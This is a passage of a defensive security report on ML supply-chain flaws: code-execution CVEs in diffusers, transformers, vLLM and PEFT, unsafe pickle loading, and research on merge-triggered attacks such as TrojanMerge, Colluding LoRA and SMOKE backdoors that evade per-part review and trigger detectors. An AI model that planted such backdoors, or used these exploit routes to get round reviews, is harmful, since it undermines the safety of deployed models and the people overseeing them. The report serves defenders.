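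In CVE-2026-44827, the two phases treated a missing name differently. A user can request a custom pipeline by name, and diffusers turns the name into the path of a Python file. If the user gave no name, the first phase correctly recorded that there was none and skipped the check, but the second phase still built a file path. Python converts an empty value to text when a program inserts it into a file name, and the result was a valid name (OSV, 2026). If the repository contained a file with that name, diffusers ran it.

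The attack did not require the victim to use any unusual option. According to the maintainers' advisory, which GCVE's *GHSA-J7W6-VPVQ-J3GM* (2026) reproduces, the pipeline could still work normally afterwards. A reviewer who read every field of the configuration file would have found nothing wrong, because the attack depended on the presence of a file. A review therefore needs to cover file names and locations as well as the contents of configuration files.

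OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026), also numbered CVE-2026-44513, describes three more ways around the same check. If a user took the model from one repository and the pipeline from another, diffusers inspected the first repository's file list but ran code from the second. If the model was in a local folder, diffusers never called the download function, so it loaded a custom pipeline from the Hub without a check. It also loaded custom components from the local folder without a check.

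The remaining flaw, CVE-2026-45804, depended on timing. diffusers fetched the configuration in one request, checked it, and fetched the other files in a later request. Each request returned the newest version unless the user had pinned a commit. Zaban and Shani measured a gap of about 0.3 seconds in which an attacker could change the repository's contents. That is too short to target a particular victim reliably, but the owner of a popular repository could make brief changes at intervals and affect some of the people downloading it. Pinning a full commit identifier prevents this attack.

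Version 0.38.0 moved the check into the function that handles every load of a custom module. This fix is more reliable than vLLM's first patches, which added the missing check to one route at a time, because any new route that uses the function now gets the check automatically.

CVE-2026-44827 fails the test because both phases are in diffusers, so a reviewer could have compared them without opening another library. The other diffusers flaws, including the one with two repositories, also fail it for this reason. All of these flaws were hard to spot, but the code that caused them was entirely in diffusers.

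### A file arrives before the user consents

CVE-2026-80047 is less serious because the downloaded code does not run if the user refuses consent. A repository can include its own routine for generating text, in a file called custom_generate/generate.py. In the affected versions of transformers, the function that loads this routine downloaded the file and copied it to a folder on the user's disk before checking for consent. The file stayed there even if the user refused.

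CERT/CC's first note, on 1 September 2026, listed versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 as affected and reported no fix. Its revision of 24 September changed the range to 4.57.0 to 5.16.1 and named 5.17.0 as the fixed version. In a statement included in the revision, Hugging Face explains that the check came before the download until 4.57.0 reversed the order. In versions 4.57.0 to 4.57.6, loading a model from a repository with such a file was enough to store it. From 5.0.0, the user also had to request a custom routine.

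CERT/CC warns that transformers might run the stored file later, while loading a model that the user does trust. Hugging Face disputes this, saying that for repositories on the Hub, the storage path and the Python module's name both include the full commit identifier, so files from different repositories or commits cannot replace each other. It has invited the reporter to send a working example. Anyone can check Hugging Face's argument in the source code, whereas CERT/CC's note describes no case in which the stored file ran. On this evidence, the flaw allows an unwanted write to disk but does not lead to code execution.

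CVE-2026-80047 also fails the test, because the flaw comes from one library performing two steps in the wrong order, and the reporter demonstrated it without a second component.

A related flaw in the same feature did run code, because transformers treated a local folder as trusted and ran a requested custom routine from it without requiring permission. SemanticDiff's *Require `trust_remote_code` to run a local-directory `custom_generate`* shows the change that added the check. This flaw and the local-folder routes in diffusers qualify the earlier advice to load models from a reviewed local copy. A local copy stops the files from changing, but some loaders have applied weaker checks to local files than to downloaded ones. The engineer should check the folder for unexpected Python files before loading from it.

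### A review procedure

A reviewer can trace values forwards from the fields of a configuration file and backwards from the places where the library loads code. Doing both is worthwhile because a value's name may change between the two.

1. Collect every configuration file at its pinned commit, including adapter_config.json and the tokenizer's files. Include nested sections, such as the settings for a model's image part, and list every Python file in the repository.
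2. Search the source of every installed library for each field's name. Start with fields that contain a repository name, a file path, a class name or a permission, since these are the likeliest to affect which code runs.
3. Look for loops that copy all fields at once and for properties that return a value under another name. In CVE-2026-4372, a search for the exact field name would have missed the loop that set it.
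4. List the functions that import or run downloaded code. In the example stack these include get_class_from_dynamic_module and get_kernel, the function through which transformers calls the kernels package. For each one, trace where the repository's name can come from.
5. Wherever one library calls another, write down which of them checks for permission. If neither contains a check on that route, treat the route as open.
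6. For each check, confirm that the permission comes from the user, that the check covers the same repository and commit as the load, and that it happens before the download.
7. Repeat the logged test run used for the inventory, with trust_remote_code off and in a container that holds no passwords or keys. This time, also log every Python file that the process imports from outside the installed packages.

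A clean log for one model is not evidence that the next model is safe. Searching the source code covers more but takes far more time, and the reviewer has to repeat the search whenever a library changes.

For the help-desk assistant, the engineer first searches the base model's config.json for auto_map, trust_remote_code and _attn_implementation_internal, and checks that the model type is the expected one. None of the three fields should be there, because the base model needs no custom code. If a loading script takes the base model's name from either adapter's adapter_config.json, that adapter's author decides which repository's config.json the library reads. The script should itself specify the base model and commit that the engineer reviewed.

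The versions in the inventory then determine which of the known routes are open.

| Flaw | Training machine: transformers 4.57.6 with kernels | Serving machine: vLLM 0.13.0, transformers 4.57.3, no kernels |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-4372 | Open to any file with the attention field | Closed, because kernels is absent |
| CVE-2026-5241 | Within GitLab's range; needs a file that selects LightGlue | Within GitLab's range; needs a file that selects LightGlue |
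| CVE-2025-66448 | vLLM absent | Fixed |
| CVE-2026-22807 | vLLM absent | Open to a file with a malicious auto_map entry |
| CVE-2026-27893 | vLLM absent | Within the affected range; needs a Nemotron or Kimi-K2.5 model |
| CVE-2026-44827 | diffusers absent | diffusers absent |
| CVE-2026-80047 | An ordinary load can store the file | Within the affected range; depends on which transformers functions vLLM calls |

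If the search of config.json finds nothing unusual, the firm's current base model should not trigger any of the code-execution flaws in the table, but the next model might. The training machine is the greater concern because the engineer tries out new downloads on it. Removing the kernels package immediately closes the most dangerous route to code execution on that machine. Hugging Face's guide for transformers 5.9.0 also lists an environment variable setting, USE_HUB_KERNELS=0, that turns kernels off, but the engineer should confirm that it works in version 4.57.6 before relying on it.

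Transformers 5.17.0 includes the fixes for all three transformers flaws in the table, and vLLM 0.18.0 includes those for the three vLLM flaws. Moving from transformers 4 to 5 is a major upgrade, so the engineer would have to test PEFT and both adapters again. Until the upgrade, the serving machine's inventory should list as a security requirement that the kernels package must not be installed. If a colleague installed it to make the model faster, CVE-2026-4372 could become exploitable without any change to the model, transformers or vLLM.

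## Checking adapter and checkpoint files against the installed PyTorch version

The German adapter in the example stack is a pickle-based file, which trust_remote_code does not cover. Whether opening it can run an attacker's code depends on the installed PyTorch version and on one argument that the loading library passes to PyTorch or omits.

### How opening a file can run code

A pickle file is a sequence of instructions that Python follows to rebuild objects. Most of them do something simple, such as storing a number or collecting items into a list. But Python can rebuild many kinds of object only by calling a function, so the format also has instructions to import a function by name and call it with values from the file. Whoever writes the file chooses the function, and can choose one that starts another program instead of one that creates a matrix. The call runs during loading, before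 the receiving program has anything to inspect.

In *BC-Breaking Change*, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki cites a case in which a ByteDance intern attacked large training runs, partly by inserting such code into checkpoints. A checkpoint is a file or folder that stores a model or an unfinished training run.

An ordinary weights file hardly needs this power. Since version 1.6.0, PyTorch has saved files as zip archives by default. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* describes the layout, in which a file called data.pkl holds the pickled structure and a separate folder holds the numbers. For an adapter, the pickled part needs to record little more than the name, type and shape of each matrix.

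The weights_only option replaces Python's usual pickle reader with a restricted one that never imports anything. When the file names a function or class, the reader looks for that name in a list of allowed names. According to comments in PyTorch's source code, the list contains PyTorch's own data types, the functions that rebuild them and a few standard containers. Loading fails with an error if the name isn't on the list, but users can add names to it.

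A safetensors file contains no instructions. It has a short header that gives each matrix's name, number type, shape and position, followed by raw numbers, so a loader has nothing to import or call. The numbers can still make a model behave badly. The format also protects only the files that use it, and a repository can hold safetensors weights alongside a pickle file that another function opens.

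For the pickle-based adapters that PEFT still accepts, Hugging Face turned on weights_only in PEFT 0.13.0, ahead of a similar change in PyTorch itself.

### The same call before and after PyTorch 2.6

Libraries open pickle-based weights with PyTorch's `torch.load` function. PyTorch's developers introduced the `weights_only` option in *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*, but left it off by default. They began warning users in version 2.4 that the default would change, and turned the option on by default in version 2.6, released on 29 January 2025 (PyTorch, 2025).

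The new default affects only calls that omit the `weights_only` argument. A library that calls `torch.load(path)` can run an attacker's code on PyTorch 2.5.1, but the same call will normally fail to load the same file on 2.6.0, even though the library's source code, version number and hash are identical. A developer who tests the call on a newer version of PyTorch will see the malicious file fail to load and may conclude that the library is safe.

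On PyTorch 2.6 and later, the old behaviour returns if a call passes its own pickle reader through the `pickle_module` argument. It also returns if a call omits `weights_only` while the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_NO_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` is set to 1. Another variable, `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD`, forces the restricted reader on every call, even one that passes `weights_only=False`. The inventory of the running process should include both environment variables.

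Upgrading PyTorch can also lead people to apply an unsafe fix. Some older checkpoints contain whole Python objects, which the restricted reader rejects. The error message lists two fixes, the first of which is to set `weights_only=False`, with a warning to do so only for a trusted file. If a programmer makes this change in a shared library, the call becomes unsafe on every version of PyTorch, so it is worth searching the installed libraries for `weights_only=False` after an upgrade.

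### Three libraries that accepted older versions

ms-swift is a framework for fine-tuning language models. A user can give it the name of an adapter on ModelScope, a model-sharing site, and it downloads the adapter and opens the weights file during training. According to GitLab's *GHSA-r54c-2xmf-2cf3* (2025), a malicious adapter could run commands on the training machine if its PyTorch version was below 2.6, and ms-swift accepted any version from 2.0. The advisory covers ms-swift up to 3.6.3 and gives no fixed version, although its references include a commit in the ms-swift repository. A firm can still close this route by upgrading PyTorch.

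LLaMA-Factory, another fine-tuning framework, had a similar flaw. Its reward-modelling mode trains a model to score answers, using a small extra layer called a value head to produce the score. LLaMA-Factory looks for this layer in a separate file, value_head.bin. When a user entered an adapter's location in the web interface, the framework fetched this file from the same repository and opened it without weights_only=True. Someone who had checked that the adapter's main weights were in safetensors could easily have missed the extra file. According to OSV's *GHSA-xj56-p8mm-qmxj* (2025), versions up to 0.9.3 are affected, and the project's setup file required only PyTorch 2.0.0 or later.

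CVE-2026-1839 concerns the Trainer, the part of transformers that runs and resumes training. A checkpoint includes rng_state.pth, which records the state of the random-number generators so that a resumed run can continue the same sequence. The Trainer opened this file inside a safe_globals block, which adds approved names to the restricted reader's list, but did not set weights_only=True. This works on PyTorch 2.6 and later, which use the restricted reader by default. On earlier versions, the block had no effect and the full pickle reader opened the file. According to Hugging Face's *Fix unsafe torch.load() in _load_rng_state allowing arbitrary code execution*, every other torch.load call in the same source file already set weights_only=True.

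OSV's *CVE-2026-1839* (2026) states that transformers is vulnerable when it runs with a PyTorch version below 2.6, but this condition appears only in the description. The version list in OSV's *GHSA-69w3-r845-3855* (2026) includes only transformers releases, up to 4.57.6 and the early candidates for 5.0.0, so a tool that matches package versions will report the flaw even on a machine with PyTorch 2.9. The fix arrived in 5.0.0rc3, and the list contains no repaired 4.x release. For a firm that needs transformers 4, the practical remedy is to upgrade PyTorch.

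### PEFT's cache files and CVE-2026-71281

According to Hugging Face's documentation, PEFT by default starts a LoRA adapter with random numbers in matrix A and zeros in matrix B. Two optional methods choose the starting values from data instead. CorDA measures how each layer's inputs vary together on sample text, and LoRA-GA uses gradients, which show how full fine-tuning would first change the weights. Both require running the base model over the sample data, so PEFT can save the results in a cache file for reuse.

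If the configuration names a cache file that exists and isn't empty, PEFT skips the calculation and loads the file. Corgea found three `torch.load` calls that do this, two for CorDA and one for LoRA-GA, and none passes `weights_only`. PEFT loads adapter weights, but not these cache files, through its own `torch.load` wrapper, which sets `weights_only=True`. According to a code comment, PEFT set this in anticipation of PyTorch's change of default.

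An attacker would therefore have to get a malicious cache file to someone who trains an adapter. Corgea suggests shared storage, results copied from a colleague's notebook and files from earlier experiments as likely routes. Loading a finished adapter should not trigger the flaw, since the calls are made while preparing for training.

OSV's *CVE-2026-71281* (2026) rates the flaw 8.8 (high). Its description says that torch.load without weights_only=True performs full pickle loading, so a malicious cache file leads to code execution. That is true of PyTorch 2.5.1 but not of 2.6 and later, because version 2.6 changed the default a year and a half before the record appeared. The three calls, as Corgea reproduces them, pass only the file's path and the device to load it onto. Because they do not pass pickle_module, PyTorch 2.6 and later use the new default, the restricted reader. The kind of file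 that the record describes should cause an error there unless someone has set the variable that restores the old default.

The record has no such condition, and Red Hat Bugzilla's *CVE-2026-71281 peft* (2026) repeats the description without adding one. Corgea writes that "common PyTorch deployments" still allow full pickle loading, but doesn't say which versions. An engineer can test each PyTorch version in a throwaway container by saving a file that refers to a harmless function outside the approved list, then loading it through the CorDA or LoRA-GA route. PyTorch 2.5.1 should accept the file and 2.6.0 should reject it.

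The missing condition affects how firms set priorities. A firm with PyTorch 2.9 will see a high-severity warning for an attack route that is normally closed. It can't clear the warning by following the record's advice, because OffSeq's *CVE-2026-71281* (2026) still listed no fixed version of PEFT on 3 November 2026. It also listed no known exploitation. A firm with PyTorch 2.5 is exposed, but the record doesn't indicate that upgrading PyTorch would remove the exposure. The listed range of affected versions ends at PEFT 0.19.1, but Corgea found the same calls in 0.20.0.

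The scores are also hard to compare. The PEFT record and CVE-2026-1839 describe nearly the same mistake: a victim opens a malicious file through a call that omits the argument. TuranSec, which assigned the PEFT number, rated the attack as simple and possible over a network. huntr, which assigned the transformers number, rated it as complex and local, with a score of 6.5. The PyTorch condition may explain some of the difference, since huntr's description includes it. I would not take the gap as evidence that the PEFT flaw is more dangerous.

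Corgea's recommended fix, passing `weights_only=True` in the three calls, is still sensible because it would make PEFT behave the same way whichever default the installed PyTorch has.

Each of these four flaws needs a malicious file, a library and an old version of PyTorch, all from different makers, but none passes the test for a composition vulnerability. A reviewer of the library alone could have seen that it called torch.load without the argument, and the danger of such calls was well known. TorchFix, a code checker that mikaylagawarecki recommends, finds them automatically. But a reviewer of the library can't tell whether a particular stack is exposed, because that depends on the installed PyTorch version.

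### When weights_only=True was not enough

PyTorch's documentation used to describe loading with weights_only=True as safe, and developers relied on that. The report in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* showed that a malicious file could still run code. The flaw affects PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier and has a critical score of 9.3 in OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025).

The flaw was in how PyTorch loaded an old tar-based file format, one of the formats it used before adopting zip archives. Alexander Lent read the fix and explained the problem in a comment on the Fedora bug report *CVE-2025-32434 python-torch* (Hanwate, 2025). PyTorch could load tar files only with the unrestricted reader, and it used that reader even when the caller had asked for the restricted one. Version 2.6.0 added a check that stops such loads.

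This undid at least one earlier repair. vLLM's maintainers had tried to fix CVE-2025-24357, a flaw that let a malicious model run code on the server, by adding weights_only=True to their torch.load calls. According to Averlon's *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw*, which reproduces the vLLM advisory, the change did not solve the problem on PyTorch versions before 2.6.0. The maintainers had used the option as PyTorch recommended, and a reviewer of vLLM's source would have had no reason to object. But the mistake was visible in PyTorch's own code, so this flaw also fails the composition test.

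A separate flaw, CVE-2026-24747, remained after the 2.6 release until PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed it. The restricted reader could apply a dictionary operation to another type of object, and it accepted files whose declared size did not match the data inside. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026) describes the result as memory corruption that could lead to code execution. Running code this way is harder than naming a function in a pickle file. *PYSEC-2026-1856* lists the flaw under the package name "pytorch" and marks only versions 0.1.2 and 1.0.2 as affected. The package that people install is called "torch", and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) covers all its versions before 2.10.0.

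Lent also commented on Alexander B's (2026) Fedora report of this flaw, arguing that any hole in weights_only=True is a real security issue because users expect the option to be safe. A few months earlier, PyTorch's developers had begun to promise less about its safety. *Serialization semantics* (2025), an updated version of the same guide, warns that the option does not prevent denial of service, in which a file makes the program crash or hang, and that memory corruption might still be possible. Even a file that loads without trouble can contain values that corrupt memory when later code uses them, as in vLLM's CVE-2025-62164.

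### What this means for the training machine

The table gives the outcome when torch.load opens a malicious pickle-based file, assuming that nobody has set either environment variable.

| PyTorch version | weights_only omitted | weights_only=True | weights_only=False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.6 | Code in the file can run | Restricted, but a file in the old tar format can run code | Code in the file can run |
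| 2.6 and later | Restricted, unless the call passes pickle_module | Restricted | Code in the file can run |

CVE-2026-24747 applies to every cell marked "restricted" for PyTorch versions before 2.10.0. In versions before 2.6, no argument makes an untrusted pickle file safe to open.

The training machine has torch 2.5.1, so it falls in the upper row. Which column applies depends on the file.

| File | How the library opens it | On torch 2.5.1 | On torch 2.10.0 or later |
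|---|---|---|---|
| Help-desk adapter | As safetensors, without torch.load | No pickle to run | No pickle to run |
| German adapter | PEFT's wrapper, with True | A tar-format file can run code | Restricted |
| CorDA or LoRA-GA cache | PEFT, argument omitted | Code can run | Restricted |
| Trainer's rng_state.pth | transformers 4.57.6, argument omitted | Code can run, unless transformers refuses first | Restricted |

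The last row is qualified because transformers may block pickle files from loading on old versions of PyTorch. In spring 2025, the developer Cyrilvallez changed the library to require PyTorch 2.6 or later for these loads, in *Force torch>=2.6 with torch.load to avoid vulnerability issue*. Safetensors files don't need torch.load, so they can still load on older versions. Transformers 4.57.6 came out well after this change, so it should block a pickle-based base model on the training machine. Current releases probably do the same.

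The refusal may not cover every call. The commit message mentions "all main files" without listing them, and the advisory for CVE-2026-1839 lists 4.x releases from after the change as affected. Either the refusal did not cover rng_state.pth or the advisory's range is too wide. The engineer can test this by saving a checkpoint from a short training run at the firm and trying to resume from it on torch 2.5.1. Even if transformers refused every call, that would not protect the German adapter when PEFT loads it, because PEFT's wrapper calls torch.load directly and has no version check.

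The best remedy is to upgrade torch on the training machine to 2.10.0 or later. PyTorch had reached 2.13.0 by the summer of 2026. Patching an old version is a poor alternative. In the forum thread *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2*, a user tried to copy ten code changes from 2.6.0 into 2.1.2 and got a series of test errors. The reply was that backporting to such an old version made little sense, and that the flaw mattered only to people who load untrusted models. The firm loads an adapter from an account it doesn't know, so that reassurance does not apply here.

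Until the upgrade, setting TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1 would move the cache files and rng_state.pth into the middle column of the version table. The tar route would stay open, so even with the variable set, the engineer should not open pickle files from outside the firm on this machine.

The serving machine has torch 2.9.0, which blocks the attack through tar files but is still vulnerable to CVE-2026-24747. vLLM 0.13.0 requires that version of torch. Converting the German adapter to safetensors would remove the pickle file from both machines without waiting for a vLLM upgrade.

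1. Start a disposable container with torch 2.10.0 or later, no network access and no passwords or keys.
2. Run PyTorch's get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint on the adapter file. It lists names outside the approved list without loading the file. An ordinary LoRA adapter should produce an empty list, though the function can miss types that the file builds during loading.
3. Load the file with weights_only=True written out in the call. If the load fails, reject the adapter or ask its author for a safetensors copy. Do not retry with False.
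4. Save the matrices as safetensors, reload them and confirm that every name, shape and number matches.
5. Replace the old file on both machines, record the new hash in the inventory and search the adapter's folder for other pickle files, which often end in .bin, .pt, .pth or .pkl.

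## Testing adapters and merged models together

Once the engineer has converted the German adapter to safetensors, neither adapter file in the example stack can run code when a program opens it. Both still change how the model behaves, and the firm wants to use them together to give customers help-desk answers in German. Even if the engineer has tested each adapter alone and found that the model still refuses the requests it should, the model may behave differently with both.

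### Why two safe parts can make an unsafe whole

Suppose a hypothetical model refuses a harmful request as long as an internal margin stays above zero. The base model's margin is 1.0, and each of two adapters lowers it by 0.6. With either adapter alone, the margin is 0.4, so the model refuses. With both, it is 1.0 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the model answers. Testing each adapter separately gives correct results but misses this failure in the combined model that is deployed.

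How readily a real model refuses depends on the topic, wording and language of the request, so a pair of adapters may fail on only some requests. The combined effect of two adapters may also differ from the sum of their separate effects, because the network's layers apply nonlinear functions to their inputs. The example also assumes that both adapters are applied at full strength. If the engineer averaged them instead, each would lower the margin by 0.3, leaving 0.4, and the pair would pass.

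Experiments with merged models show that averaging the weights of two models that refuse does not always produce a model that refuses. It would if the margin changed linearly with the weights, because the average of two positive margins is positive.

### Models that turned harmful when merged

In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an attack called TrojanMerge on the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral model families. In each family, they altered two published models and merged the altered versions. They then sent 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, to the original, altered and merged models. The table gives the percentage of requests that drew a harmful answer.

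| Model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, original | 3.1 | 1.0 | 25.0 |
| First model, altered | 26.3 | 23.3 | 23.1 |
| Second model, original | 8.1 | 1.9 | 21.9 |
| Second model, altered | 29.0 | 3.1 | 26.2 |
| Originals merged | 1.9 | 3.1 | 24.0 |
| Altered models merged | 71.9 | 81.0 | 85.4 |

The merged original models were about as safe as their sources, so merging by itself did no damage here. The merged altered models, however, answered most of the harmful requests, far more than either of their sources did.

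The table only partly supports the paper's claim that the altered sources are comparable to their originals. Three of the six altered models gave harmful answers at least 20 percentage points more often than their originals, and the first Llama 2 model's rate rose from 3.1% to 26.3%. Anyone who compared that model with its original would have become suspicious. The altered models also did worse on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The smallest drop was from 65.0% to 59.7%, and one Mistral model's score fell from 64.1% to 48.1%.

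A reviewer without the original would have found it harder to notice a problem. An attacker can present an altered model as a new one, and a harmful response rate of 26% would hardly stand out, because an unaltered Mistral model has a rate of 25%. TrojanMerge therefore meets the test for a composition vulnerability only if the reviewer has nothing to compare the parts with.

The result also depended on how the team merged the models. Where the paper doesn't specify the settings, the team searched for those that produced the most harm, so the bottom row of the table is closer to a worst case than to an average. When the researchers gave one Mistral model 90% of the weight instead of 60%, the harmful response rate fell from 84.8% to 46.9%. When they applied only 40% of the combined change to the Llama 3 base model, the rate was 20.0%. The attack was strongest with equal or nearly equal weights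 and the full change, which a user might well choose by default.

Li and colleagues also tried a published defence, a merging method that searches for weights that keep the model safe. It gave nearly all the weight to one of the two sources. They count this as a failure of the defence, but the merged model is almost the same as that source, which mostly refused harmful requests when used alone. The user would lose the benefit of merging but would probably keep the refusals.

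### The same effect with adapters

TrojanMerge altered complete models. *Colluding LoRA* (2026) describes a similar effect with LoRA adapters for several open language models. Each adapter seemed harmless and useful alone, but a particular set of them made the model comply with harmful requests that contained no secret phrase or unusual wording. Promptfoo's *Colluding LoRA Emergent Harm*, an entry in a catalogue of language-model weaknesses, gives the example of one adapter for writing style and another for mathematics. The model did its task and refused harmful requests with either adapter alone, but with both it answered requests from the AdvBench and HarmBench test sets.

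The entry lists Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 2B as affected and records no independent reproduction. Its identifier is Promptfoo's own, not a CVE number.

*LoRango* (2026) gives more detailed figures for adapters that alter image generators. It tested pairs of adapters for two versions of Stable Diffusion, an open model that makes pictures from text. Each adapter worked as advertised when loaded alone, for example by applying a style. When a user loaded both adapters in a pair, the model produced something the user had not asked for, such as a different subject. The first adapter leaves a faint pattern in the network's intermediate values, and the second responds strongly only when that pattern is present.

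An AI judge checked 3,000 images for each condition. On SDXL, the unrequested change appeared in 98.7% of images with both adapters loaded, and in 2.8% and 3.4% with only one or the other. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it appeared in 97.9% with both, and in 3.8% and 4.6% with only one. Clean adapters never produced it. The low single-adapter rates would be hard to use as a warning, because a reviewer who doesn't know which change to look for would have to notice it in a few images out of a hundred.

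Colluding LoRA and LoRango both pass the composition test because the harm requires two adapters. Someone who reviewed either adapter alone would probably find that it works.

### One altered model and unknown partners

In all of these attacks, someone has prepared every part. The same is true of MergeBackdoor, an attack published in 2025 in which several apparently clean models form a backdoored one when merged. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase.

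*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SMOKE, an attack in which the attacker alters only one model, without knowing which models a user will merge it with or by what method. The researchers tested SMOKE on Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3.5 by merging the altered model with one or two ordinary models fine-tuned from the same base. Each test used 120 harmful requests.

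Before merging, the altered models answered none of these requests, with or without the trigger phrase. After merging, they answered between 85.8% and 95.8% of requests that contained the phrase. Without the phrase, the merged Qwen models still answered none, and the merged Llama models answered between 8% and 18%.

Comparing the altered model with the original would not have helped in this case. Without the trigger phrase, the original Llama model answered 8.3% of the harmful requests and the altered one answered none, so the altered model looked like an improvement. An ordinary refusal test on the finished merge might have raised suspicion about Llama, because merges of clean Llama models answered only 2.5%, but it would have shown nothing wrong with Qwen.

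Chen and colleagues also tried BEAT, a detector that examines requests as they reach a model and tries to pick out those with a trigger. They scored it by how well it ranked requests with the trigger above requests without it, where 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect. On the same attack, BEAT scored between 50% and 57% for the altered models and between 94% and 100% for the merged models. But BEAT needs requests that contain the trigger, and a tester who doesn't know the phrase can't supply them. It is therefore more useful as a monitor on a running server than as a test before release.

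The scores for harmful answers in this study are based mainly on keywords, so some may be wrong. An error of a few points would not change the finding, because the rates rose from zero to more than 85%.

SMOKE passes the composition test even though only one of the combined models is malicious. Its backdoor stays inactive until merging with a second, harmless model shifts the malicious model's weights.

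### Backdoors that survive merging

Some attacks use merging but would also work without it. *LoRATK*, published in 2025, showed that an attacker could train one backdoor adapter and merge it with many adapters that improve a model at some task. The merged adapters kept both the backdoor and the improvement. An attacker could therefore make infected copies of popular adapters with little effort, and people would download them for their real benefits.

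Merge Hijacking, another attack from 2025, puts a backdoor into one language model that is meant to remain after a user merges that model with others, but the backdoor does not always survive. Chen and colleagues adapted the attack to make models answer harmful requests, to compare with their own attack. The altered Llama model responded to the trigger on 48.3% of requests before merging and 5.0% after they merged it with two other models by adding the weight changes.

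In these attacks, one part already contains an active backdoor, and merging only spreads or hides it. The attacks fail the composition test because that part is harmful on its own. A reviewer who does not have the trigger may still miss the backdoor, but could miss it just as easily in a single, unmerged malicious adapter.

If harm appears only when parts are combined, the tester has to build and test the combination, because testing each part separately will not find it. If a backdoor survives merging, testing the suspect part is at least as informative as testing the merged model, and sometimes more so, since merging can weaken the effect. A firm that downloads a merged adapter often cannot get the parts, so it has to rely more on knowing who made the adapter and what it was made from.

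### Adding products or adding factors

Software can merge two LoRA adapters by adding their products BA, or by adding the B factors and the A factors separately and then multiplying the sums. These methods give different results, so an instruction to merge two adapters is incomplete unless it specifies the method.

Take the smallest possible case, in which each factor is a single number. The first adapter has B₁ = 1 and A₁ = 2, and the second has B₂ = 3 and A₂ = −1. Adding the products gives

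B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ = 2 − 3 = −1

Adding the factors first gives

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = 4 × 1 = 4

The difference of 5 comes from the cross terms, B₁A₂ + B₂A₁ = −1 + 6. Each cross term multiplies a factor from one adapter by a factor from the other. Neither adapter's author trained for these products or could have tested them.

PEFT adds the matrix products of two LoRA adapters whether it loads them side by side or folds each into the base weights in turn. According to *LoRango*, the standard loader for image models also adds each adapter's full change, multiplied by a fixed scale. PEFT can also combine adapters into a new one with `add_weighted_adapter`, which offers several methods.

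| Method in PEFT | What it combines | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Both adapters active, unmerged | Products | −1 |
| Each adapter merged into the base weights | Products | −1 |
| add_weighted_adapter with "cat" | Products, by placing the factors side by side | −1 |
| add_weighted_adapter with "svd" | Products, then compressed to a chosen rank | −1, but larger matrices may lose detail |
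| add_weighted_adapter with "linear" | Factors | 4 |

The name "linear" is misleading because a reader would probably expect the method to add the weight changes. A library can change such details between releases, so the engineer should check how "linear" behaves in PEFT 0.19.1. To test this with the example above, the engineer can attach two rank-1 adapters with those numbers to a layer with one input and one output, set α and both merge weights to 1, and see whether the combined change is −1 or 4.

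Merging two adapters with "linear" produces a different model from loading them side by side, because the software adds their factors. If an engineer tests the adapters side by side and then merges them this way for the server, the merged model may be harmful even though the test found the pair safe. A pair that is harmful side by side may also do nothing once merged, so testing only the merged model can miss the harm.

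Checking the factors separately also fails in federated training, where participants train a shared adapter on their own data and send updates to a server. In some systems, each participant submits A and B as separate matrices. A server that only looks for abnormal values in each matrix doesn't check their product, which changes the model. Suppose the server accepts any factor up to 3, and honest participants usually send one factor near 3 and another near 0.5, for a product of about 1.5. An attacker can send 3 and 3, both within the limit, for a product of 9. The server should multiply the factors and check the product.

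### How strongly to apply each adapter

Merging methods also differ in how much of each adapter they keep. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) used five methods to merge the same four public adapters into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested the resulting models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Method | What it does | GSM8K problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No merge | Base model only | 70.7% |
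| Plain sum | Adds all four changes in full | 60.3% |
| Task Arithmetic | Adds half of each change | 70.5% |
| TIES | Drops small changes and settles conflicts of sign | 71.2% |
| DARE | Drops changes at random and enlarges the rest | 62.2% |
| MagMax | Keeps the largest change to each weight | 68.5% |

The merging method affected scores on HumanEval, a programming test. A plain sum of the changes cut the score from 62.8% to 44.5%, while adding half of each change cut it to 56.1%. These tests measure ability, so they cannot show which method is safest, and a method that preserves a model's skills may preserve an attack equally well. The TrojanMerge attack still worked after merging with plain weighted sums, TIES or DARE, with average harmful response rates above 77% for each.

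Before merging, Aharon and colleagues checked whether each adapter's configuration file listed the right base model and whether its weight change was large enough to matter. Only 7.5% of 80 randomly chosen public adapters passed both checks. One adapter's page presented it as suitable for Llama 3.1, but its adapter_config.json listed Llama 3 as the base. Including it in a merge of four adapters reduced the GSM8K score by 21.7 points, compared with 9.2 points when the team replaced it with a suitable one. Another adapter, supposedly for programming, changed the weights so little that the model behaved as it did without the adapter.

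The first check compares names as text, so it may reject an adapter trained on an identical copy of the base model under another account's name. The 7.5% figure therefore probably overstates how many adapters are unusable. Still, both checks are easy to run, and an adapter with the wrong base can spoil a merge even when nobody is attacking. However, the paper notes that an adapter with a backdoor could pass both checks.

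### Merged and unmerged versions of one adapter

Even a single adapter can behave differently after merging. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained adapters to make two language models less swayed by hints such as "I believe the answer is B". They first evaluated the adapters after merging them into the base weights. To check whether merging mattered, they then compared merged and unmerged versions of 51 trained adapters on 3,406 prompts.

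Before looking at the results, the researchers decided to count a merged version as equivalent if it gave the same answer on at least 99% of the prompts and if each of three overall rates, such as accuracy, differed by no more than 0.02. Only three of the 51 merged versions met both conditions.

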